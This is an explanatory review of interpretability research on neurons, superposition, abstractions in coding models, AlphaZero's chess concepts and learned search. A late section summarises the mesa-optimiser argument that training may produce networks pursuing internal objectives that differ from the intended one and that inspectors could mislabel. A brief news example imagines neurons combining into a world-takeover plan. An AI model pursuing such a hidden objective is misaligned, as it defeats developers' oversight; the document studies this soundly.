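Recursive generalisation and packing both make one neuron respond to several things, but for opposite reasons. The difference is easiest to see in the neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron in a language model adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Later layers therefore receive the same vector, apart from its size and sign, whatever activates the neuron.

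Suppose a neuron responds to "diy" and adds a vector that makes words like "drill" and "shelf" more likely. The phrase "do it yourself" needs the same effect, so training only has to connect a new input to the neuron. The vector and everything later layers do with it can stay the same. In the break-even condition for reuse, this new connection is the routing, and it is small compared with the part being reused. Packing is different because the second input needs a different effect. If the neuron were also used for Norwegian verbs, it would make "drill" more likely whenever one appeared, and other neurons would have to cancel this.

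*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the same Anthropic research programme as this account of neurons, gives a real example. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Passwords and Gospels look unrelated, and an automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John, but the neuron's function is obvious once we know what it adds.

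The "iy" neuron is a less clear case of reuse. Each stage resembles the one before it, but the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" have little in common. The neuron's history explains why it responds to both, but predicting when it will activate still requires knowing about both.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They supposed the network was storing the car across those neurons for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. If so, there is little reason to think the network was storing the car there. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

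### InceptionV1 retrained

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata thinks this was because the architecture overloaded the later layers. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

This experiment shows that a network of that size can learn the task with readable neurons, if we trust his judgement of what is readable. By itself, it does not show that the original network was free of packing, because the new architecture may have removed the packing. His evidence about the original comes from retraining the old architecture and tracking the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they had spread into adjacent concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

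Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran out of room, the small ones should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. In these experiments, squeezing a network into fewer neurons made the neurons broader but not arbitrary. Compression may still make a network harder to inspect, since Cammarata thinks the narrow neurons of large models are easier to recognise.

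### The audits of language models

Cammarata's figures for language models have received the most attention. They come from preliminary audits, the main one of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. That audit counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in recent language models can take either sign, so one neuron can have two poles. The neuron adds its vector when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative.

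He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The share with one job is lower for whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and even those may have two jobs in total.

Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. His 2023 project at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons interpretable.

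| Year | Model | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | An automated description predicts the neuron's activations well | 1.7% of neurons |
| 2023 | A small one-layer model | A human rater scores the neuron from 0 to 14 | Median score 0 |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

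The two results for GPT-2 XL are not directly comparable. In 2023, an AI model had to write a description of each neuron and then use it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail because the description was poor, or because the meaning did not determine how strongly the neuron responded to each word. The newer criterion asks only whether the neuron has one main meaning. The AI tools that write the descriptions have also improved a great deal, so the increase reflects some mixture of better tools and an easier criterion. Comparing 1.7% with 90% is even less valid because those figures also come from different models. The newsletter thezvi, which praises the essay, criticizes this comparison for the same reason.

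With a sample of only 500 neurons, chance would shift a result of 70% by about four percentage points either way, but the choice of what counts as one meaning could shift it much further.

### How loose the standard for one meaning is

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

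Cammarata largely concedes that the number depends on the standard, explaining in a footnote that it changes with the threshold for weak activations, among other things. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, so whether it has one meaning depends on whether those responses count. He says he included a figure only because early reviewers felt lost without one. He thinks why things share a neuron matters more. In the small samples he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when he considers only strong activations.

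This reply works better against the theory of arbitrary packing than against Nanda. If a neuron's two jobs are related, the pairing is not arbitrary, but an inspector who knows only one job will still misread the neuron whenever it does the other. The problem also predates the essay. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists the lack of a stated threshold among the reasons researchers stopped reading neurons directly, along with the failure of readings to carry over from one study to the next. It proposes that researchers declare in advance which inputs they are testing and the unit in which they will measure the response. Two teams that did this for Qwen3-32B could at least find out whether they disagreed about what the neurons do or about what counts as a job.

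### The technical paper

Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Others were far more enthusiastic, including several OpenAI employees, one of whom thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI may have had a commercial interest in the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks between the two about an acquisition or partnership.

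Cammarata had called the essay a working hypothesis and promised technical results. Cammarata and four co-authors published them on 10 November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If weak activations contribute this little, leaving them out of a neuron's description is easier to justify.

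Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. The majority of neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. Counting modes is a better way to count meanings than judging by how the texts look, because modes depend on how the network uses the neuron. But "the majority" is a weaker claim than 90%, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

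Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Detection: a second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: the second model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
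- Synthesis: the model wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a description that said "Colorado" and missed the tornadoes would still score very well. Synthesis has a similar weakness, since a description can pass by getting one meaning right. Simulation is more demanding because it measures how much of the neuron's effect the description captures, though only over the range where the neuron is most active. Together the tests are much stronger evidence than a hunch, but they do not confirm the 90% figure because they used a different model and a different measure.

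### What labels leave out

Nanda also worries that even if every neuron had one meaning and a correct label, the picture would still be incomplete, because neurons act in combination. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. According to Newsroom America, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models, and that the essay misleads the public about this.

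Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because labelling a neuron does not explain the circuits it belongs to. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit is easy to label, but nobody has explained how the model recognises that a journal reference requires addition.

Cammarata replies that, as in a crossword, each neuron researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. He therefore thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining a chosen part. He calls the stronger form of this claim highly speculative, and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

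The number of neurons involved is some evidence against his view. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it had to keep for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without experts), though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them. Even with a perfect label for each neuron, an inspector of the largest Gemma 3 model would have to combine about 286,000 labels to account for one token.

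They also question how representative the Goodfire model is. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When that expert's neurons are counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. They have not yet tested whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used.

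### Independent evidence on packing

None of this replicates Cammarata's audit. At the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai had promised but not published a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

The nearest independent evidence comes from Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the 50-neuron toy network trained on the fourth power of the error, each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 unrelated outputs whenever it was active. If language models packed concepts the same way, unrelated concepts should appear together much more often than Shone and Dunlap found, unless most of the contributions are too weak to detect.

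Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually keeps answering a factual question correctly until researchers alter many of its neurons. Those neurons generally represent things related to the fact, so the fact is spread out but still readable. In packing, by contrast, the neurons that store a fact need not represent anything related to it.

### Sparse probing and the missing curve detectors

Two earlier studies are harder to reconcile with the essay. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called sparse probes, to detect features of the text from only a few of a model's neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a feature, the model may have a neuron dedicated to it, but if the probe needs several, the feature may be spread among them. The researchers tested more than 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

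The results differed by depth. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to broad features of the context, such as whether the text is in French. In the early layers, combinations of neurons identified compound terms such as "social security", although each neuron also responded to many other phrases. The middle-layer results appear to fit Cammarata's account, and the early-layer results appear to fit superposition.

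He could answer that the phrases may share something nobody noticed, as the cat and the car did. Later layers may also never use the combinations the probes found. Both are possible but need testing on these neurons. The early layers of language models are still one of the better places to look for real packing.

The other study is of InceptionV1, whose early layers contain curve detectors. Each of these neurons responds to a curve at a particular orientation, but some orientations have no neuron. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on these layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

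The splitting is weak evidence for superposition. An autoencoder is trained to account for each activation pattern with a few features, and cat faces and car fronts activate different sets of other neurons. It could therefore assign them separate features even if the neuron that responds to both detects only a V shape. The extra curve detectors are more of a problem for Cammarata because they don't correspond to any single neuron. They might be combinations of neighbouring detectors, which would all respond somewhat to a curve at an orientation between theirs, but someone inspecting one neuron at a time would still miss them. Cammarata blames the disorder in InceptionV1 on an architecture that overloaded the late layers, but that explanation doesn't obviously apply to these detectors, which are in the early layers.

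## Abstractions: internal quantities that stand for many cases

An accurate label tells an inspector what makes a neuron or direction active, but not whether the network uses it for anything. An abstraction has to meet a stricter standard. It is an internal quantity that takes the same value for many different inputs and is all that later computation needs to know about them. If A(x) is the value for input x, then

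output = g(A(x), r(x))

where r(x) is whatever else the answer properly depends on, such as the language of the prompt. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Trevi Fountain is in" could both give A the value "Rome". To finish either sentence, the rest of the network would need only that value and the language.

A feature can track a category without being an abstraction. Suppose a direction responds to ancient ruins, and most of the ruins in a dataset are in Rome. A researcher could then use the direction to predict quite accurately whether the answer is "Rome", even if the network never uses it to choose a city.

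### The swap test

To tell the two apart, a researcher can copy the quantity from one run into another. This is the interchange test for reuse with an added control, and it has two halves:

1. Different value: replace the Colosseum's value with the Eiffel Tower's. The answer should change to "Paris", and nothing else should change.
2. Same value: replace the Colosseum's value with the Trevi Fountain's. Nothing should change.

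Each half detects a different mistake. A quantity that the network ignores fails the first half but passes the second, because swapping it never has any effect. A quantity that represents the whole landmark may appear to pass the first half, since the answer does become "Paris", but swapping in the Trevi Fountain would then affect other answers, such as the building's age. Zhang and colleagues tested the second half by swapping intermediate answers in two-step questions.

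The test has to start from a guess about what the quantity stands for, and a network can fit more than one guess.

### Function, language and strategy in coding models

Programming suits the swap test because one function can be written in many languages, and running the program shows whether it works. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested whether language models represent what a program computes separately from how they write it. They describe a task by its function f, its programming language λ and its strategy s, which is either iteration (a loop) or recursion (a function that calls itself). Their hypothesis is that the model's internal state Z is roughly a sum:

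Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Z₀ is common to all tasks, and each of the other terms depends on only one choice. If this is right, subtracting the state for "add the digits, in Java" from the state for "multiply the digits, in Java" cancels Z₀ and the Java terms, leaving Z_F(multiply) − Z_F(add). Adding this difference to the state for "add the digits, in Rust" should make the model write a Rust program that multiplies the digits, even though no Rust program was used to compute the difference.

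The researchers first had to find where a model stores this state. Each prompt described a task and ended with the same formatting instruction. They let the model read the whole prompt, then blocked its attention to the description while it wrote the program. The model could then use only what it had stored at the positions of the formatting instruction.

Christensen and colleagues screened 26 models in this way on 310 coding tasks (31 functions in each of ten languages). A program had to give the right output on six test inputs. Three of the functions were invented so that a model could not rely on memory alone. The best coding models still solved many of the tasks without access to the description. The researchers call the information stored about the task a compiled state, by analogy with a compiled program. Many of the best coding models have layers that attend only to nearby text or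 carry a running memory, so their architecture may make them more likely to store the task like this.

### Transport, installation and composition

The three main tests start from prompts that specify less and less of the task:

| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the researchers add | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Function and language | New function minus old function | The new function in the same language |
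| Installation | Language only | Function minus "no function given" | That function in the same language |
| Composition | Neither | A function edit and a language edit, estimated separately | That function in that language |

Transport and installation can also change the language or the strategy. The researchers applied the edits to the keys and values at the formatting instruction. Attention heads store these numbers at each position. Keys determine how much attention a position receives, and values determine what the heads copy from it.

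The edits worked in the three models that had done best in the screen (two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen3.6). They also worked in RWKV-7, which carries a running memory instead of attending to earlier text. Edits estimated without the target language generally recovered most of the effect of edits estimated within it. Composing a function with a language also worked well, but adding a strategy at the same time was much harder. The edits did not work in Pythia-6.9B, an older model trained on little code.

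This comes close to the first half of the swap test, and composition makes the test particularly demanding because the prompt mentions neither the function nor the language. But the main tests used only four functions of a number's digits: their sum, their product, the sum of their squares and the count of even digits. The edits also came from prompts with the same wording as the prompts they were applied to. When Christensen and colleagues varied the wording, the edits still worked, but less often.

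The closest forerunner is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues described in 2024. They took the activity of certain attention heads while a model followed a pattern in examples, and used it to make the model perform the same task in another context. Function vectors could be combined only to a limited extent. Davidson and colleagues reported in 2025 that instructions and examples for the same task produce function vectors through largely different mechanisms. A model may therefore have more than one internal representation of what a person would consider a single task.

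### What the compiled state leaves out

An abstraction should discard details that later computation does not need. Christensen and colleagues tested whether the compiled state does this by showing models an example program and asking them to write the function in the same language. With the example in view, Gemma-4-31B copied it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. When it could no longer attend to the example, it never produced an exact copy, but 31 of its 40 programs still worked, so it had retained enough to write the function without retaining the whole text. RWKV-7 produced exact copies in 35 of 40 cases from its running memory alone, so its state retained far more than the function.

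The state can also transfer between languages. The researchers copied it from a prompt with one example program into a prompt that had no example and asked for a different language. The result worked in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. These figures cover only examples that the model could already reproduce from its compiled state. For one algorithm in Qwen3.6-27B, that was 13 of 90 examples.

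Averaging over several example languages can remove part of the function along with the differences between the languages. One invented algorithm, "kanex", adds 1 to each digit before summing, so 472 gives 5 + 8 + 3 = 16 instead of 13. In Gemma-4-31B, the state from a single example produced a correct program in 42 of 50 cases, but the average over examples produced the ordinary digit sum in all ten languages. A researcher who looked only at the average would have found a familiar abstraction and missed the step that adds 1.

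The additive formula is also approximate. When the researchers took an iteration edit from Haskell, whose programs usually avoid explicit loops, and applied it to Java, the model wrote valid Java in a Haskell-like style. The strategy term had carried some information about the language. Christensen and colleagues suggest adding a correction that depends on both strategy and language. An inspector would then need to know about particular combinations of the two as well as each one separately.

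They also tested whether an operation such as "square the result" has a representation that works with different functions. They estimated each edit from other functions, languages and wordings, then applied it to a new case. The edit produced the right program in 111 of 160 cases in RWKV-7 but only 48 of 160 in Gemma-4-31B. None of the control edits worked. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program contained a recognizable but incorrect attempt at the operation. The representation therefore carried over to new functions, but it was not always enough to apply the operation correctly.

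### A toy transformer with short and long attention

Christensen and colleagues studied where such states come from by training small transformers on artificial sequences. Each sequence combined one of three functions with one of eight languages. The function set the pattern of symbols. In one function, for example, every third symbol was usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. The language determined which tokens represented the symbols, and all eight languages shared some tokens.

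Storing a shared part once saves dimensions. Suppose 20 sources each need 10 dimensions for a mechanism they all share and 5 for their own details. If each source has its own copy of the mechanism, the total is 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions. With one shared copy, the total is 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

The researchers trained one design that could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, and another that could attend to the whole sequence. Both came within 0.001 nats (about 0.0014 bits) of the lowest possible loss on next-token prediction. They then hid the informative part of each sequence, as in the coding experiments, and tried to add a function and a language at a run of blank tokens. Composition succeeded in 99% of trials with the short attention window and 9% with full attention.

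The second figure does not show that the full-attention model lacked abstractions, because it might have had a reusable representation somewhere other than the blank tokens. Even when its prompt specified the right function and language, it passed only 0.08 of the tests once the researchers hid that part of the prompt. It had stored almost nothing about the function at the blanks, presumably because it could look back at the prompt. The short-window model had to pass the information forward from token to token, so it was available at the blanks. The two models also differed in depth, eight blocks against four, so the attention window may not explain the whole difference.

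The result does show that two models can predict equally well but respond very differently to the same edit. It also complicates the argument from compression, because both designs could have saved the same number of dimensions on this data, but only one developed a reusable state at the place the researchers examined. What a network needs to carry forward seems to affect where an inspector can find its abstractions. In Mistral-Small-3.2, a full-sized language model, the same kind of edit largely failed at the formatting instruction, and Christensen and colleagues again do not conclude that the model lacks such abstractions.

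### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) expect good performance to hide poor internal organisation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if it splits one concept into separate mechanisms that do the same job in different contexts, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. The researchers compare such a representation to a program full of copied and slightly altered code. The alternative, a unified factored representation, has one mechanism for each concept and keeps unrelated concepts apart.

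Kumar and colleagues' main example is two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One can draw each hidden neuron's activity the same way. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second, which has the same design, from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

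The skull is nearly symmetrical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. When the researchers varied single weights, they could change the height of the mouth in the bred network while leaving the rest of the skull intact, but in the trained network the whole image was distorted.

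No test of outputs could distinguish these networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene. The skull is also evidence against the claim that training favours short descriptions, which is the first premise of the argument that compression leads to opacity. The picture's symmetry would allow a shorter description, which a network of this design can represent, but gradient descent did not find it.

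One picture may have been too little data. In modular addition, networks kept memorised answers until they had enough examples to favour the general rule. Kumar and colleagues say a network trained on many skulls might learn one representation of symmetry for all of them, or might just accumulate more fractured parts. Gradient descent may not be the cause either. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with a fixed target image and no human choices, and it produced larger networks than the original breeding had. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so later changes could build on that symmetry.

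*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives another reason to expect fractured solutions, which is that unified ones are rare among the representations that solve a problem. Ordinary training may not be enough to produce them. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes encouraging unified representations by adding a term to the training loss that rewards regular internal patterns like those in Picbreeder networks.

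The evidence from language models is weaker, because most of it consists of inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence that the model used different mechanisms. But a model with a single adding mechanism could make the same mistake if the wrong numbers reached that mechanism. GPT-4 answered both versions correctly, but it could have done so with either one mechanism or two. A swap test between the two prompts would be more informative than either result.

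They also cite the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 as an example of fractured knowledge, because the model combines narrow rules instead of using one general procedure. But the model also uses at least one of those rules in contexts other than ordinary sums.

The coding results are compatible with the fractured-representation hypothesis. Christensen and colleagues found a common way of specifying a function, but the model might still use separate machinery in each language to turn that specification into code. A transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello may have this kind of structure. According to Kumar and colleagues, it learned to represent the state of the board, which is the same for many different sequences of moves. But later analysis found that it computed the board state using a large collection of narrow rules, such as one for updating three squares after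 a move to A4 when two particular squares were occupied. Someone inspecting the network could therefore identify the board state but still have to understand hundreds of rules to explain how the network computed it.

### Whether abstractions match human concepts

Even a clean abstraction may not match a concept people have a word for, but the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect that many will. It holds that the physical world determines which summaries are useful. For example, predicting how a gas will push on a distant piston requires its pressure, not the position of every molecule. Any system making such predictions with limited resources will benefit from the same summary, so people and neural networks should often arrive at similar concepts.

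If the hypothesis is true, pressure to compress should make networks easier to read, because the best short summaries would be ones people already use. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what to expect if AI systems instead develop concepts that do not match ours. With better tools alone, interpretability would still yield at best weak rules of thumb that fail in new situations, and nobody could reliably express human concepts in the system's own terms.

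The hypothesis allows two systems with different senses, data or goals to compress the same world differently, because which summary is useful depends on what they need to predict. For example, a physicist studying a gas and a chemist testing it for contamination need different information about it.

Chris Olah has suggested that how easily people can understand a model's concepts may change with its capability. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a curve that Olah used to draw, though Hubinger cautions that the account is his own interpretation. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper until around human level, where they stay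 crisp but become increasingly alien.

The first part of the curve has some support. Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier, and Cammarata later found narrower, more recognisable neurons in larger versions of InceptionV1. The final decline was a conjecture. On this account, small networks are hard to read because they have too little capacity, and very capable ones because they have learned concepts that people lack. Hubinger adds that the decline may apply only to unaided human inspectors, and that people with help from AI systems might still understand the models.

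### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess can be used to test the last part of the curve because programs have played it better than people for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this result. But the result shows only that the information is present, and AlphaZero might not use it the way a person does.

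Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations and looked for the sparsest direction that met certain constraints, such as separating the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. To test the method, they strengthened the directions for known concepts, and AlphaZero did better on puzzles that required those concepts. This is stronger evidence than prediction alone because it shows that the directions affect which moves AlphaZero chooses.

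The researchers then kept only directions that contained information missing from human games and that helped another AI system choose AlphaZero's moves. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the concepts these directions represented, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Correct before | Correct after |
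|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The fourth grandmaster's gain was one extra puzzle. The puzzles used before and after practice were different and may not have been equally hard, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may also have learned more than some of the scores show, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

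The players' comments show more clearly what was new. In one position, the grandmaster had moved a bishop directly to its final square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated it. The pawn's new position later made a queen sacrifice possible. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess, but the player had missed this way of combining them. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position, because it has none of the habits human players acquire.

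The study therefore shows that people can learn at least some concepts from a system that plays better than they do, but it cannot show how many concepts are beyond them. The researchers looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction and kept only those they could teach to another AI system, so the grandmasters never saw concepts too complicated to meet both conditions.

### Compact policies and internal search

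A chess program can store good moves or, more compactly, a way of searching for them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that pressure for compact solutions may lead training to produce networks that search, which they call mesa-optimisers. A mesa-optimiser looks through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. This objective may differ from the one the developers trained it on.

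Their argument from compression has four steps:

1. Some tasks require a very complex policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.
2. Training tends to favour networks with low complexity.
3. A search procedure can be a short description of a complex policy, because it specifies how to find good actions instead of listing them.
4. Training on such tasks will therefore tend to favour networks that search.

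Hubinger and colleagues use a maze as an example. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the route through it passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each. Listing the turns takes 10,000 bits. A path-finding program of 300 characters takes 2,400 bits, so a learner that selects the shortest description would choose the program. It could then solve other mazes, even if it had trained only on this one. If the route passed only 100 junctions, the list would take 100 bits, and the learner would choose the list instead.

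A second argument in the same paper concerns variety instead of description length. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and the network faces N situations that each need a different policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits of training. Whatever is left goes into preparing for the N situations separately, so each one receives a total of

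(P − f(x))/N + x

One more bit of search adds 1 to this total and subtracts f′(x)/N, the extra training it requires divided by the number of situations, so it is worthwhile whenever f′(x) is less than N. For example, if another bit of search requires 1,000 more bits of training, it is worthwhile when there are more than 1,000 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

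The second step of the compression argument is the most doubtful. The modular addition experiments suggested that training does not simply minimise program length. The Othello network learned narrow rules when a general procedure would have been shorter to state. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that gradient descent sets each weight directly. Evolution could specify a brain only through a much smaller amount of DNA, so it was under more pressure to produce a compact design.

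The third step is sound but incomplete, because search is only one way to make a policy compact. The trigonometric circuit for modular addition replaces thousands of stored answers without searching. Hubinger and colleagues note that tic-tac-toe needs only a few simple rules. A preference for short policies would favour search only where no comparably short direct rule exists.

Training might not produce search even where search would be the shortest solution. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes, and a partly formed search procedure may be no better than none. Search also takes time to run, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, which favours answers worked out in advance during training. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be less likely when running time is penalised and more likely when the network can store intermediate results in memory.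 A language model that writes out its reasoning has this kind of memory, so the fixed number of layers limits it less.

If a network learned to search, its behaviour could be hard to predict even if its weights were simple. An inspector might understand exactly how it compared plans without knowing which plan it would find in a new situation. The inspector would most need to identify the network's objective, which is an abstraction because it reduces many different outcomes to a single score.

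An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how easily an inspector could mislabel an internal quantity. A network learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and both would produce the same behaviour throughout training. An inspector who found an internal quantity that was high near every door could reasonably label it "door". Swapping its value between two training mazes would not expose a mistake, because the doors are the only red things in those mazes. The inspector would need to test it in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

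## What makes a subroutine hard to inspect

A subroutine can be hard to inspect for five reasons besides the risk of choosing the wrong label. It may involve many neurons, compute something that has no familiar name, or play a different role in each task. Other parts of the network may hide the effect of removing it, and an accurate description of it may be too long for anyone to understand. Compression and reuse cause some of these difficulties and relieve others.

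### A program made as short as possible

Imagine that a programmer has to make an online shop's code as short as possible without changing what it does. The original has ten separate passages that round a price to the nearest cent, one function that adds tax and another that subtracts a discount. It also has three numbers that all happen to be 20: the tax rate in per cent, the number of products on a page and the number of days customers have to return a purchase. The programmer saves text in three places:

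1. One rounding function replaces the ten passages.
2. One function, `adjust(price, rate)`, adds tax when the rate is positive and subtracts a discount when it is negative.
3. One constant, `n = 20`, replaces the three numbers.

The program is now shorter, but each of these lines serves more purposes. The rounding function makes the code easier to read, because someone who understands it knows what happens in all ten places. The `adjust` function is still easy to describe, but a reader can't tell what it is for in a particular line without finding out where the rate came from. The constant `n` can only be described by listing its uses, and anyone who changed it to raise the tax rate would also lengthen the product pages.

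Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding helps explain the difference. As *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises it, people understand something better if they can generate more information about it from less memorised information. A reader who remembers the rounding function can predict what ten lines of the program do, but remembering that `n` is 20 doesn't help unless they also remember its three meanings.

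A shared library, which is a collection of functions for many programs to use, can help or hinder a reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general function takes five hours to understand and each use of it takes another hour to trace. Ten uses then take 15 hours, while ten simpler functions that take two hours each would take 20. But if each use of the general function takes two and a half hours to trace, the total rises to 30 hours. The library also hinders a reader who cares about only one of the ten tasks, because that task takes at least six hours to understand instead of two.

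This calculation has the same form as the break-even condition for reuse, but it counts a reader's hours instead of a network's bits. The two can give different results, because a connection that takes few bits to specify may take a person days to trace.

### Five sources of difficulty

A network might represent "Rome" by slightly raising the activations of 300 neurons, and someone who examines those neurons one at a time will learn little. Either superposition or a penalty on large weights can cause this. Suppose ten neurons already carry the same signal and a later layer needs to read it at full strength. Reading it from one neuron takes a weight of 1, whose square is 1. Reading a tenth of it from each neuron takes ten weights of 0.1, whose squares add up to 0.1. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, therefore favours reading from all ten neurons, whereas a penalty on the number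 of connections would favour reading from one. Whether compression causes this difficulty therefore depends on what is limited or penalised.

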